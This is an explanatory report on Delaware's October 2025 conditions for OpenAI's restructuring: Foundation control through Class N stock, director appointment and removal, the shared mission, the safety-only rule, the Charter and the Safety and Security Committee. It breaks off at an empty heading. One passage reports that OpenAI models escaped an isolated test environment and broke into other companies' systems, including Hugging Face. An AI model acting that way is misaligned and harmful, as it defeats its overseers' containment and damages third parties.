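# Delaware's October 2025 conditions on OpenAI Foundation control and board structure

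## The two OpenAI entities and the legal force of Delaware's conditions

OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, consists of two main legal entities, both Delaware corporations. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit whose mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans, benefits all of humanity. OpenAI Group PBC is the for-profit company that runs the business. The Foundation controls OpenAI Group but owns only about a quarter of it. This arrangement took effect on 28 October 2025, when OpenAI completed what it called a recapitalization. The same day, Delaware's Attorney General, Kathy Jennings, announced that she would not object to the reorganization, subject to conditions on the Foundation's control of the company, the mission of both entities and the membership of their boards. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, had reached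 a parallel agreement with OpenAI a day earlier.

### The old structure and the plans to change it

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., now called the OpenAI Foundation. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to finance its work. By 2025 this subsidiary was a limited liability company (LLC) that the nonprofit managed directly. Investors could earn profits up to a cap, and the nonprofit had a right to everything above it. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by a group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee and staff of two advocacy organizations, the mission took priority over profit throughout the business in those years. OpenAI had also reserved the governance of AGI for the nonprofit, and the rights of Microsoft, a major investor, did not include AGI technology.

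OpenAI came to see the structure as an obstacle to raising money. In December 2024 it proposed to turn the LLC into a public benefit corporation that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would become a minority stockholder and hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care and education.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of other people the company affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. The directors may therefore give up some profit for a public goal, but they do not have to put that goal first. Not For Private Gain pointed out that only stockholders have recourse if the directors disregard it. The December plan also did not commit the new company to OpenAI's mission as its public benefit.

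On 5 May 2025 OpenAI changed course and announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the new PBC. Jennings's office credits "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general, and OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, has acknowledged that talks with them changed the plan. The announcement also confirmed that the profit caps would go, but it didn't define "control". In a letter that month, Not For Private Gain cited reports that OpenAI had not yet decided whether the nonprofit could dismiss the company's directors, and warned that the revised plan would not, by default, create an enforceable duty to put the mission first. Meanwhile, OpenAI was contesting a petition to Bonta from nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations. Its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. OpenAI and the two states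 settled the details of control only in October, after months of negotiation.

The table follows Not For Private Gain's comparison of the old structure, the abandoned plan and the result.

| | Structure from 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Result in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control of the business | Direct management | A minority stockholder's powers | Appointment and removal of directors; approval rights on safety and security |
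| Mission ahead of profit | Yes | No | On safety and security issues only |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | About 2% of equity, by 2023 reports, and all profits above the caps | Roughly 9–19% of equity, by press reports | About 26% of equity, and a warrant |
| Attorney general's oversight of the business | Yes, through the nonprofit | Almost none | Through the Foundation's powers and the agreed conditions |

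At closing, the Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, worth $135 billion according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* (2025). Employees and other investors, including the Japanese group SoftBank, held the rest. The Foundation's warrant entitles it to an undisclosed number of extra shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

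The Foundation's control comes from a separate class of shares, the Class N stock, which carries the right to appoint directors regardless of the size of the Foundation's financial stake.

### Why Delaware had a say

A nonprofit has no stockholders who could sue if its directors failed them, and the public it serves is usually too scattered to act for itself. In Delaware, the Attorney General represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's authority comes instead from a statute on charitable trusts that also covers out-of-state nonprofits with business or assets in California.

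Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024 in response to news that OpenAI meant to convert, before OpenAI published its December plan. Her office hired the law firm Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman as independent counsel and the investment bank Moelis & Company as financial adviser. Owen Lefkon, the state's director of fraud and consumer protection, took part in the talks with OpenAI. Jennings's spokesperson told The Philadelphia Inquirer that such intervention at the level of a corporate charter "does not happen often" and usually concerns nonprofit hospitals.

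The review had three stated aims. Jennings wanted the public safety mission to take priority, undiluted by the PBC's financial interests. She also wanted the nonprofit to keep control of the PBC and to receive fair treatment in the transaction, both in money and in access to OpenAI's technology.

Outsiders can do little to check the financial part of that last aim, because OpenAI has not disclosed the details of the old profit caps or the full terms of the new warrant. Without these, they cannot work out whether a 26% stake and the warrant make up for the nonprofit's lost claim on profits above the caps. Moelis presumably could, but the press release gives no figures from its analysis.

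### What a Statement of No Objection is

Jennings set out her decision in a Statement of No Objection. She could have gone to court on behalf of the nonprofit's beneficiaries to oppose the transaction, but she declared in the Statement that she would not, because OpenAI had made certain commitments. The Statement is neither a license for the new company nor a court order. Fortune (2025) described it as a regulatory hurdle that OpenAI had cleared, which is right about its practical importance but could suggest a license. The Delaware Office of the Governor's *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI* (2025) used looser language, referring to a "settlement" and to an agreement by OpenAI "to stay a nonprofit", although the business is now in a for-profit company.

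The Delaware press release summarizes eight commitments, while the Statement has at least 19 numbered paragraphs. Most of these paragraphs have a counterpart in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The Delaware paragraph numbers given here come from an appendix in which Not For Private Gain (2026) matched the two documents. The wording of the shared terms is California's, except where Delaware's press release covers the point.

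Under paragraph 22 of California's text, Bonta "shall not object" in reliance on what OpenAI told his office, including that the deal is "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. His non-objection also requires no material change that would have made the information out of date, no omission of material facts, and approval by the nonprofit's own board. In paragraph 28 he "reserves all rights and waives none". Jennings's non-objection likewise depends on OpenAI keeping its commitments, and she too kept the right to go to court.

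Two of California's substantive paragraphs have no Delaware counterpart. Paragraph 1 commits OpenAI to keeping the headquarters of both entities in California, subject to the boards' legal duties and the nonprofit's ability to advance the mission. Paragraph 6 concerns the charitable assets that the nonprofit holds in the state. Both attorneys general are entitled to 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control of OpenAI Group, a change to its mission or a cut in the Class N rights, but only California's is also entitled to notice of a move of either headquarters out of the state. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta counted OpenAI's staying in California among the concessions he had won. These terms concern local interests, and their absence does not weaken Delaware's conditions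 on control or governance.

### What happens if OpenAI breaks a condition

Two days after the closing, the *Financial Times* published a warning from Jennings that "we are not shy to go into the courtroom to benefit the public", which Not For Private Gain quoted. It is less clear what she could win in court, since her press release mentions no fine, no procedure for reversing the transaction and no other remedy for a breach.

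California's memorandum is firmer in form. Representatives of both sides signed it, neither side can end it without the other's written consent, and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. But it doesn't list remedies either, which leaves open what a judge would order.

An attorney general could take at least two routes, one of which is to enforce the commitments themselves. Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI bound by its terms with both states. That reading is easy to defend for California, which has a signed agreement. It is less obvious for Delaware, whose document is titled as a statement of one office's position, though OpenAI would have difficulty arguing that the promises it made to win a non-objection were optional.

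The other route is older than the Statement and does not depend on it. The Foundation's directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the nonprofit and its mission, and the Attorney General can sue if they neglect those duties. In principle, as Not For Private Gain argues, she could step in if they appointed OpenAI Group directors who undermine the mission, or failed to remove them. She could also step in if the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release, allowed a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons. Such a case would be hard to prove, because directors can usually give a respectable reason for a judgment call.

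Specific conditions help because it is much easier to show that a company failed to publish a report than to show that its directors were disloyal. Delaware law would not otherwise have required OpenAI Group to report publicly on its mission. Both offices also get information regularly, because senior people from OpenAI Group must be available to meet them every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year. If a transaction triggers the 21-day notice, the attorneys general can hire experts to study it at the Foundation's expense.

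Both routes depend mainly on the Foundation. The only parties to California's memorandum are the Attorney General and the nonprofit, although many of the promises concern what OpenAI Group will do. State oversight of the company therefore depends on the Foundation's willingness to use its powers, or on the state's readiness to sue when it does not. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen doubted from the start that the Foundation would use them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that he called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit. His objection concerns the Foundation's conduct more than the wording of the conditions, so better wording would not answer it.

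The states also have less leverage now that the transaction is complete. Before 28 October 2025, the attorneys general could threaten to hold up a transaction that OpenAI badly wanted. Investors now own shares in the new company, so a court would probably be reluctant to unwind the transaction. The states seem more likely to win an order requiring compliance with a particular condition.

### Delaware's actions since the closing

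For most of the first year, any oversight by Delaware took place out of public view, and nothing about the timing or content of the required meetings is public. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI's compliance with each condition. It found none plainly broken and marked three as "potentially noncompliant", but it could only presume compliance with many of the others.

Both states then took public action over a security failure at OpenAI. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into other companies' systems. The main victim was Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. Bonta opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI for details of its model security (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, 2 October). *California attorney general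 subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, from CBS News, linked the demand to a series of incidents. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2 November 2026) reports that Delaware's Department of Justice has also served an investigative subpoena. This is Delaware's first publicly known formal step against OpenAI since the recapitalization. A subpoena compels a company to hand over information, and it is not a finding that OpenAI broke any of the conditions.

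The office of Attorney General, which enforces the conditions, was up for election in November 2026. Two months earlier, Baker (2026) reported in *AI money floods into Delaware's race for AG* that a new political group with ties to the AI industry was paying for advertisements in the Democratic primary. Jennings was still Attorney General in mid-October, when she joined other states in a filing about another chatbot company (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings seeks consumer protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*, 2026). Her term runs until January 2027, when the winner of the November election will take charge of both the subpoena and the conditions.

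## How the Foundation appoints and removes the company's directors

Delaware's first condition is that the Foundation keeps "control and oversight" of OpenAI Group. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's summary, this includes the sole power to appoint the company's directors, "as well as the power to remove" them. Other paragraphs list company actions that need the Foundation's written approval and give its safety committee authority over models.

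Control in this sense differs from majority ownership. In an ordinary company, the other stockholders could outvote a 26% holder on every board seat.

The Foundation can appoint and remove OpenAI Group's directors, but it does not run the business. When the nonprofit managed the old LLC, the nonprofit's board could decide who led the company. In November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, though he returned within days. OpenAI Group is a Delaware corporation, so its own board manages the business and hires the executives. To get a new chief executive or a different product strategy, the Foundation would now have to persuade OpenAI Group's directors or replace them. Not For Private Gain called this "a significant downgrade" from the nonprofit's earlier "management-level control". That seems right, although no other stockholder has comparable power to choose the whole board.

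### Class N stock

The Class N stock is separate from the ordinary shares that make up the Foundation's 26% stake. It carries both the right to appoint directors and the approval rights. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, only the Foundation holds these "special voting and governance rights", appoints every member of OpenAI Group's board and "can replace directors at any time".

The Foundation's board chooses each of the company's directors, and the Foundation appoints them using its rights as holder of the Class N stock. Other stockholders have no say, so even an investor who bought 60% of the ordinary shares could not fill a seat. Bracy and Aguilar (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the company's board.

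The Class N stock may consist of a single share. Bracy and Aguilar refer to "a special share", and according to Donovan's *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, the company's certificate of incorporation authorizes 17,870,000,001 shares of common stock. The one share above the round number could be the Class N share, though Donovan does not identify it. The rights belong to the class of stock, so the number of shares does not affect the Foundation's power as long as nobody else obtains any. OpenAI Group cannot issue more Class N stock without the Foundation's approval.

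### How stockholders can remove directors

The word "sole" applies to appointing directors but not to removing them. The California Department of Justice's memorandum makes the same distinction, giving the Foundation's board the "sole power and authority" to appoint directors but only "the power and authority" to remove them. OpenAI accurately says that the Foundation can replace directors at any time, but omits that others can also remove them.

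According to Not For Private Gain, Article V of the certificate also lets stockholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but stockholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The group does not specify which classes of stock can vote, but it writes that the Foundation's 26% of "those shares" would make a removal harder, which implies that the Foundation's ordinary shares count toward the vote.

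Suppose OpenAI Group has nine directors. Stockholders could dismiss at most three of them in a year, so removing all nine would take three votes spread over at least two years. The Foundation would choose every replacement, and California's memorandum does not forbid it to reappoint the people just dismissed.

Even one such vote would be difficult to win if the Foundation opposed removal. If each ordinary share carries one vote and the two-thirds threshold applies to all votes, not only those cast, the other stockholders would have needed about nine-tenths of the 74% they held at closing. Microsoft held 27% and the rest held 47%, so removal could not have passed without Microsoft's support.

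The 26% has probably shrunk since then. Not For Private Gain (2026) valued the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion in September 2026, and CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* valued the whole company at $852 billion in June. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a stake of about 23%, but this is a rough estimate because the two figures come from different dates, and OpenAI has not published it. A later fundraising would have changed the stake very little, because the sum described in Deutscher (2026), *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, was worth less than 1% of the company.

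| Foundation's share of the votes | Share of all other votes needed to remove a director |
|---|---|
| 26% (at closing) | 90% |
| 23% (estimate for 2026) | 87% |
| 15% (hypothetical) | 78% |
| None (if it sold all its ordinary shares) | 67% |

The last row qualifies Bracy and Aguilar's point. Selling the ordinary shares would not affect the Foundation's power to appoint directors, but it would make the directors it appoints easier to remove.

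Not For Private Gain objects to the removal vote because stockholders could use it against directors whom they consider too devoted to the mission. Without the cap, the group argues, stockholders could in theory cancel the Foundation's power to appoint directors by immediately dismissing everyone it chose. With the cap, and with thresholds this high, the vote looks usable only in the rare case when nearly all investors agree. It could still influence directors without being used, because a director who expects Microsoft and the other large holders to unite against a decision has a personal reason to avoid that decision. The Foundation can remove a director more simply, by a vote of its own board, while other stockholders would have to organize a stockholder vote.

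### The actions that need the Foundation's approval

Six actions by OpenAI Group require the Foundation's prior written approval, under paragraph 5 of Delaware's Statement and paragraph 7 of California's memorandum, so that the directors the Foundation appoints cannot rewrite its right to appoint them. Some of these actions also require the 21 days' notice to the Attorney General, which covers changes of control and mission, and any amendment to the certificate that would end the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors or materially reduce its other Class N rights. The second column below shows whether each of the six requires that notice.

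| Action that needs the Foundation's approval | Notice to the Attorney General |
|---|---|
| Amending the company's Corporate Governance Guidelines | Not required |
| Amending Article III of the certificate, which states the mission | Required |
| Agreeing to or completing a "Deemed Liquidation Event" or a sale of material assets | Required if control changes |
| Issuing more Class N stock | Required if control changes or an amendment cuts the Class N rights |
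| Issuing or creating other stock that can vote on the election of directors, with an exception for Class B stock | Required if it ends the Foundation's sole right to appoint |
| Changing the certificate or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the Class N holder | Required if the change is to the certificate and is material |

In venture financing, a "Deemed Liquidation Event" usually means a merger or sale after which the existing owners no longer control the company.

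Most of the Foundation's approval rights protect the structure of control. They give it no veto over budgets, loans, commercial contracts, the choice of chief executive or the sale of new ordinary shares. The Foundation can affect those decisions only through its influence over the directors, except where safety or security is at stake and its safety committee has authority. Not For Private Gain called the approval rights "robust", and they mostly are for the narrow purpose of protecting that structure.

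The last item covers only changes that affect the Class N holder "disproportionately and adversely", so a change that hurt every class of stock equally would not need approval. The exception for Class B stock lets OpenAI Group authorize more of it, and issue it in acquisitions and similar transactions, without asking the Foundation. The reason for this exception is unclear, because it would be unnecessary if Class B stock had no vote on the election of directors, yet the Foundation is supposed to be the only body that appoints them. Perhaps the Class B vote matters only for removals, or would take effect only if the Foundation no longer held Class N stock. If it matters for removals, the company could dilute the Foundation's votes on them by paying for acquisitions with Class B stock.

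The 21 days give the Attorney General time to study a transaction and, if necessary, to sue, but they do not give her a veto. California's text offers some protection against a company that tries to use up the notice period by withholding information, because a notice that omits material facts does not count as filed and the Foundation would still owe a complete one. But some important events would not require notice. Under the same text, the Foundation could replace most of OpenAI Group's board, or stockholders could dismiss a third of it, without telling either state in advance.

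In September 2026, Not For Private Gain identified no event that had triggered the notice and no public sign that OpenAI Group had taken any of the six actions without approval. It also found that the certificate had not changed since the recapitalization.

### What happens if the Foundation gives up its Class N stock

Under California's memorandum, the Foundation keeps its control and approval rights only "so long as" it holds Class N stock. The Foundation's board decides when, "if ever", to give up that stock. Jennings's press release states the commitment to retain control without the stock condition, but Not For Private Gain matches her paragraph 1 with the California paragraph that contains the condition.

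The largest gap in the conditions on control is that they do not stop the Foundation from giving up control, although they do stop OpenAI Group and its investors from taking it away. If the Foundation gave up control, it would lose the right to appoint directors and all six approval rights at once.

An attorney general could challenge the surrender in court because the Foundation's directors owe their duties to the mission. The surrender would be difficult to defend if the Foundation had received only money in return, or nothing. The 21-day notice requirement should also apply, because the paragraph that contains it does not depend on the Foundation holding Class N stock. OpenAI might argue that the Foundation owes notice only before "consenting to" a change of control, which suggests a transaction proposed by someone else, not a voluntary surrender. A court would be unlikely to accept this,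 because the notice requirement would then not cover the most complete loss of control possible.

### What a public offering would change

Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported on 8 June that OpenAI had submitted a confidential S-1, the registration document that the Securities and Exchange Commission reviews before an initial public offering (IPO). In September Altman ruled out an IPO in 2026, saying there was a lot to do first on safety and alignment (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). By 1 December the company expected to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Investor demand in its private fundraising had fallen short, and it had cut its target from $30 billion to no more than $20 billion.

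The Foundation would still appoint every director after an IPO, because the public would buy ordinary shares and the IPO would not in itself affect the Class N stock. An IPO is not among the six actions that need the Foundation's approval. New shares would reduce the Foundation's percentage of the ordinary stock, and therefore its share of the vote on removing directors. Ownership would also become more dispersed, making a two-thirds majority harder to assemble unless a few large funds led the effort.

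The greater risk to the Foundation's control is that OpenAI Group could weaken the Class N rights in an IPO. Companies commonly adopt a new certificate and rearrange their classes of stock when they go public. Any change that weakened the Class N rights would need the Foundation's written approval, and the Attorney General would be entitled to 21 days' notice of any material reduction in them. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers will survive an IPO, and has asked the Foundation to publish any approvals it gives in the process. Granting these modest requests would settle much of the uncertainty before investors buy shares.

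Other critics have focused on the IPO's risks to investors. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic organizations, wrote to the SEC urging that OpenAI fully disclose its governance risks and what they could cost investors. Bracy and Aguilar, who belong to the coalition, argued in July 2026 that the SEC should pause the IPO or attach conditions to it until OpenAI does so. They expect OpenAI to be the first charity of its kind to take a company it controls public. They object that investors would be buying into a company whose board answers to the Foundation, which must put its mission ahead of the share price and could sell its own shares while keeping control. They also object that the company's certificate does not define the "safety and security" decisions the Foundation has authority over.

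The coalition worries that investors do not realize how much power the Foundation has, while Not For Private Gain fears that the Foundation has too little power or will not use it. Disclosure would help both groups. The SEC mainly judges whether a company has told investors enough, not whether its structure is wise, so it is more likely to demand a fuller description of the Class N stock than a change to it. A public S-1 could also show which stockholders vote on removals and what the Class B exception is for.

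### Control as a defense against takeovers

A less flattering explanation for the Foundation's powers is that they help entrench the company's directors. In February 2025, three months before OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, the *Financial Times* reported that the company was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover by Elon Musk, a co-founder who had become a rival. It noted that companies often issue such rights to "entrench the power of founders". Not For Private Gain cited this report and argued that if most of the Foundation's directors were loyal mainly to OpenAI Group, the power to appoint and remove directors would chiefly strengthen them against large stockholders such as Microsoft. Because nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, they would largely be reappointing themselves.

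The structure would work well as a takeover defense. Many companies protect themselves with a staggered board, which lets stockholders replace only about a third of the directors each year, but a patient bidder can still win control in two annual elections. At OpenAI Group, a bidder who owned every ordinary share outside the Foundation's stake could dismiss a third of the board each year but could never fill a seat. The stockholder vote that Not For Private Gain regards as a threat to the mission is also one of the few checks on entrenched directors.

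None of this proves that OpenAI's motive was defensive, because an owner committed to the mission would also want to keep out a buyer with no interest in it. The two attorneys general also had their own reasons to insist on nonprofit control, whatever OpenAI had been considering in February. A dispute in which the Foundation used its powers against the company's management would be better evidence, for example if it dismissed a director over a safety decision that investors supported. Not For Private Gain's September 2026 review mentions no such dismissal.

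## One mission for both entities, and when it overrides stockholders

The Foundation's power to choose OpenAI Group's directors would mean little if those directors could run the company purely for profit. Three of Delaware's conditions concern the directors' goals. OpenAI Group must have the same mission as the Foundation. It must carry out that mission using the principles in the OpenAI Charter, which OpenAI first published in 2018. On safety and security issues, its directors may consider only the mission.

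The law and the deal require the Foundation to rank its charitable purpose above profits, but they require this of OpenAI Group only on safety and security. On everything else, the company can share the Foundation's mission and still trade it off against investors' returns. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' scorecard on the first year of the deal, does not make this distinction when it argues that OpenAI was never likely to put its charitable purpose above profits, although both the law and the deal oblige it to.

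### The shared mission and the word "safely"

Delaware's condition protects the mission in the Foundation's certificate of incorporation, as paragraph 3 of the California Department of Justice's memorandum makes explicit. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, from April 2025, quotes the mission as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". OpenAI Group's certificate now states this mission as the company's public benefit. The OpenAI Foundation also uses this wording on its website, and the company uses it in a policy agenda published in June (OpenAI, 2026).

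Fortune (2026) reported in February that OpenAI had removed all references to safety from the mission statement in its tax filings. OpenAI had changed the statement six times across nine filings of Form 990, the annual return of US nonprofits. Earlier forms described a mission to build AI that "safely benefits humanity", unconstrained by a need for financial return, but the 2025 form contained neither phrase.

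This did not breach the condition. A tax return summarizes a charity's mission but cannot amend its certificate. Months before the deal, Not For Private Gain quoted the purpose from the certificate, and it did not contain "safely" either. OpenAI replaced a looser summary with the certificate's wording.

The Delaware Department of Justice's own press release gives critics better support. Its description of the nonprofit's mission contains the phrase "including through the safe development and distribution of such technology", so Jennings's office evidently regarded safety as part of the mission. A court could well agree, since it is hard to see how unsafe AGI would benefit all of humanity.

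The removal of the phrase about financial return may be more revealing. According to The Fletcher School, investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI in late 2024 on terms that would turn the money into debt unless it became a more traditional for-profit business. After that, it would have been hard for OpenAI to describe its work as unconstrained by a need for financial return.

California's text fixes the Foundation's mission only "as of the Recapitalization", and the 21-day notice requirement covers changes to the company's mission but not the Foundation's. This gap is small in practice because the two missions must be identical. Changing the Foundation's mission would require a matching change to the company's, which would entitle the attorneys general to notice.

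### The duty to balance, and the exception for safety

Section 365 of Delaware's General Corporation Law requires a PBC's directors to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects and the public benefit. The law does not rank the three, so a shared mission does not by itself determine how much weight directors must give it. Directors satisfy the duty if their decision is informed and disinterested, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve of it.

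Under this standard, directors could delay a profitable product for the sake of the mission or release it for the sake of profit, and a court would rarely overrule them. To sue over how directors balance the two, stockholders generally need to own at least 2% of the shares, individually or together, a threshold the Foundation easily meets.

The old LLC's operating agreement put the mission first on every issue, as Not For Private Gain noted in May 2025, but OpenAI Group's certificate does so only on safety and security issues.

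Section 141(a) of the same law puts a corporation's board in charge of the business "except as may be otherwise provided" in the statute or the certificate, so a certificate can change how directors exercise their powers. Article III of OpenAI Group's certificate requires directors to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest", when dealing with "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise".

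Besides investors' interests, those last four words exclude the interests of employees, customers and business partners, which Section 365 would normally let a director weigh. On safety issues, these groups count only as members of the humanity that AGI is supposed to benefit.

The rule also covers decisions by members of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. Members who also sit on OpenAI Group's board owe duties to its stockholders, who might sue them over an expensive delay. Having the rule in the certificate would make such a suit much harder to win. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organize the Not For Private Gain letters, called the mission-only rule and the committee's power to halt deployments "silver linings", according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*.

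The main weakness of the rule is that commercial success can count as a means to the mission. A director could argue that revenue from a new model will pay for safety research, or that OpenAI must stay ahead of less careful competitors, without mentioning stockholders' interests. Not For Private Gain also pointed to a 2025 policy submission in which OpenAI described its mission as building AI that helps people solve hard problems. On that reading, almost any useful product advances the mission, and releasing it earlier advances the mission sooner.

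The rule therefore bars directors from acting for a particular reason, but they can often reach the same result for a reason it allows. Only a record of their deliberations would show which reason they acted on. Not For Private Gain calls on the attorneys general to require the committee to document its reasoning at the time of important decisions, such as releasing a model.

### Which decisions the rule covers

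No public document defines "safety and security". The closest thing to a definition is that the phrase includes everything committee members do and decide in that role. This is partly circular, because the committee's approval right extends to company actions "relating to safety and security". The table applies the published wording to some examples.

| Decision by OpenAI Group's board | Likely standard | Why |
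|---|---|---|
| Delaying a model that may be dangerous | Mission only | The committee's powers expressly cover releases |
| Monitoring a model during internal tests | Mission only | The committee oversees development as well as deployment |
| Setting the price of a subscription | Ordinary balancing | Price has no direct connection with safety or security |
| Lobbying on taxes | Ordinary balancing | The rule does not mention lobbying |
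| Lobbying against an AI safety law | Unclear | The subject is safety, but the activity is political |
| Signing a military contract | Unclear | The terms may be partly commercial and partly about safety |

The rule leaves out a lot, including pricing. Cheap access to AI would arguably help spread its benefits to all of humanity, but the directors may set a higher price because investors want one.

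Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule does not explicitly extend to lobbying, where the company's commercial interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI could argue that the rule covers the safety of its own systems, not its political positions. But the certificate refers broadly to "issues related to the OpenAI enterprise", and OpenAI's June 2026 policy agenda lists "frontier model safety, security, and accountability" among its priorities. It would be awkward for OpenAI to argue that its position on a law about testing its own models was not a safety issue.

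OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon in February 2026. The fee and length of such a contract are ordinary business terms, but the safeguards that stay on the model and the uses the contract forbids look much more like safety issues. "Security" probably does not mean national security here, since the committee's remit concerns the "processes and practices" of developing and deploying models. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose whether the committee had reviewed the contract and to publish the contractual language on the scope of "safety and security".

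More ambitiously, an essay in Tech Policy Press proposed that the company's certificate spell out what it means for AGI to be safe and to benefit all of humanity. A detailed definition might go out of date quickly, but even a list of examples would make it harder for directors to classify an inconvenient safety issue as ordinary business.

### The Charter's promise to stop competing

The Charter sets out four principles: broadly distributed benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and a cooperative orientation. Its most unusual promise is that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. The stated aim is to avoid a race late in AGI development that leaves no time for adequate safety measures. The Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggests that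 a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

A lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got", in a *Financial Times* report that Not For Private Gain quoted. California's paragraph commits OpenAI Group only to "publish" the Charter, though it describes the contents as the principles the company "will use". Delaware's summary more directly describes the company as "using the principles" to carry out its mission.

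Not For Private Gain argues that the promise does not legally bind OpenAI Group because it is not in the company's certificate. That is correct for the directors' duties under corporate law. If OpenAI ignored the Charter, Jennings could still argue that it had broken a commitment she relied on. She would have trouble proving it, because the Charter does not settle who decides whether a rival is "value-aligned". A judge would also be reluctant to order one company to help another. California's memorandum does not expressly require OpenAI to get approval or give notice before it edits the Charter.

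The mission-only rule could give the promise some force. If OpenAI Group's directors concluded that continuing to compete was dangerous, they would be deciding a safety issue and would have to disregard stockholders' losses. But they could avoid that conclusion by finding that no rival qualified.

The Charter, including the promise, was still on OpenAI's website in September 2026. OpenAI had said little about how it regarded the promise, even though Altman had said in an interview that he expected the company to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. The June policy agenda names five newer principles, beginning with "democratization", as the guide to OpenAI's work. Adopting more principles doesn't break any condition as long as the company still uses the Charter's. Not For Private Gain also objects that OpenAI sometimes describes its mission as building AGI. The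 promise makes sense only if the mission is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, whoever builds it.

### The powers of the Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board, and its chair may not be a director of OpenAI Group. The committee oversees safety and security practices for developing and deploying models across OpenAI. A committee of one corporation has no automatic authority over another, so the conditions require a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's actions relating to safety and security.

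OpenAI has not published this contract, although California's Attorney General is entitled to a copy and to any material amendments. The memorandum requires the approval right to be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization". The nonprofit's board set out the committee's authority in a resolution of 15 September 2024, but that is also unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell how broad the earlier practice was. If the committee had reviewed only major releases, OpenAI Group could argue that the approval right covers only those.

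The committee can also require measures to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even where OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit the release. Those thresholds come from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published procedure for assessing dangerous capabilities and deciding what safeguards a model needs.

This independence is useful because the framework is out of date. As of September 2026, OpenAI had not updated it since April 2025, so it mentioned neither the two-entity structure nor the committee's power to stop a release. By then OpenAI had determined that its Astra models might have critical cyber capabilities, but the framework specified no safeguards for that level. In May 2026 the company published a narrower and weaker Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California and EU rules. Under California law, violations of this second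 framework can lead to fines of up to $1 million each, so OpenAI has a stronger legal incentive to follow it than to follow the first.

The best public evidence of the committee at work is the May 2026 testimony of its chair, computer scientist Zico Kolter, in the trial of *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI. Kolter said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" and that its requests for information had held up releases on many other occasions, and he reported no pushback.

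Two formal delays partly answer Robert Weissman's complaint in The Philadelphia Inquirer that the nonprofit's control was "illusory". But Not For Private Gain found no public details of when or why the committee had acted. The committee predates the recapitalization, so the delays may too. The company's lack of pushback could mean that it respects the committee, or that the committee never asked it to give up much.

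The Foundation's finances could also affect the committee's judgment. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the 15-year limit on the Foundation's warrant for extra shares rewards speed. The mission-only rule bars committee members from considering the Foundation's interest as a stockholder, but they might reason that a richer Foundation could do more for the mission.

OpenAI says the committee continues its existing role across the whole organization. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* quotes the company's claim that its new structure is "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today", but is more skeptical, noting that the Foundation's directors "largely defer to Altman".

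### Staff, technology and services for the Foundation

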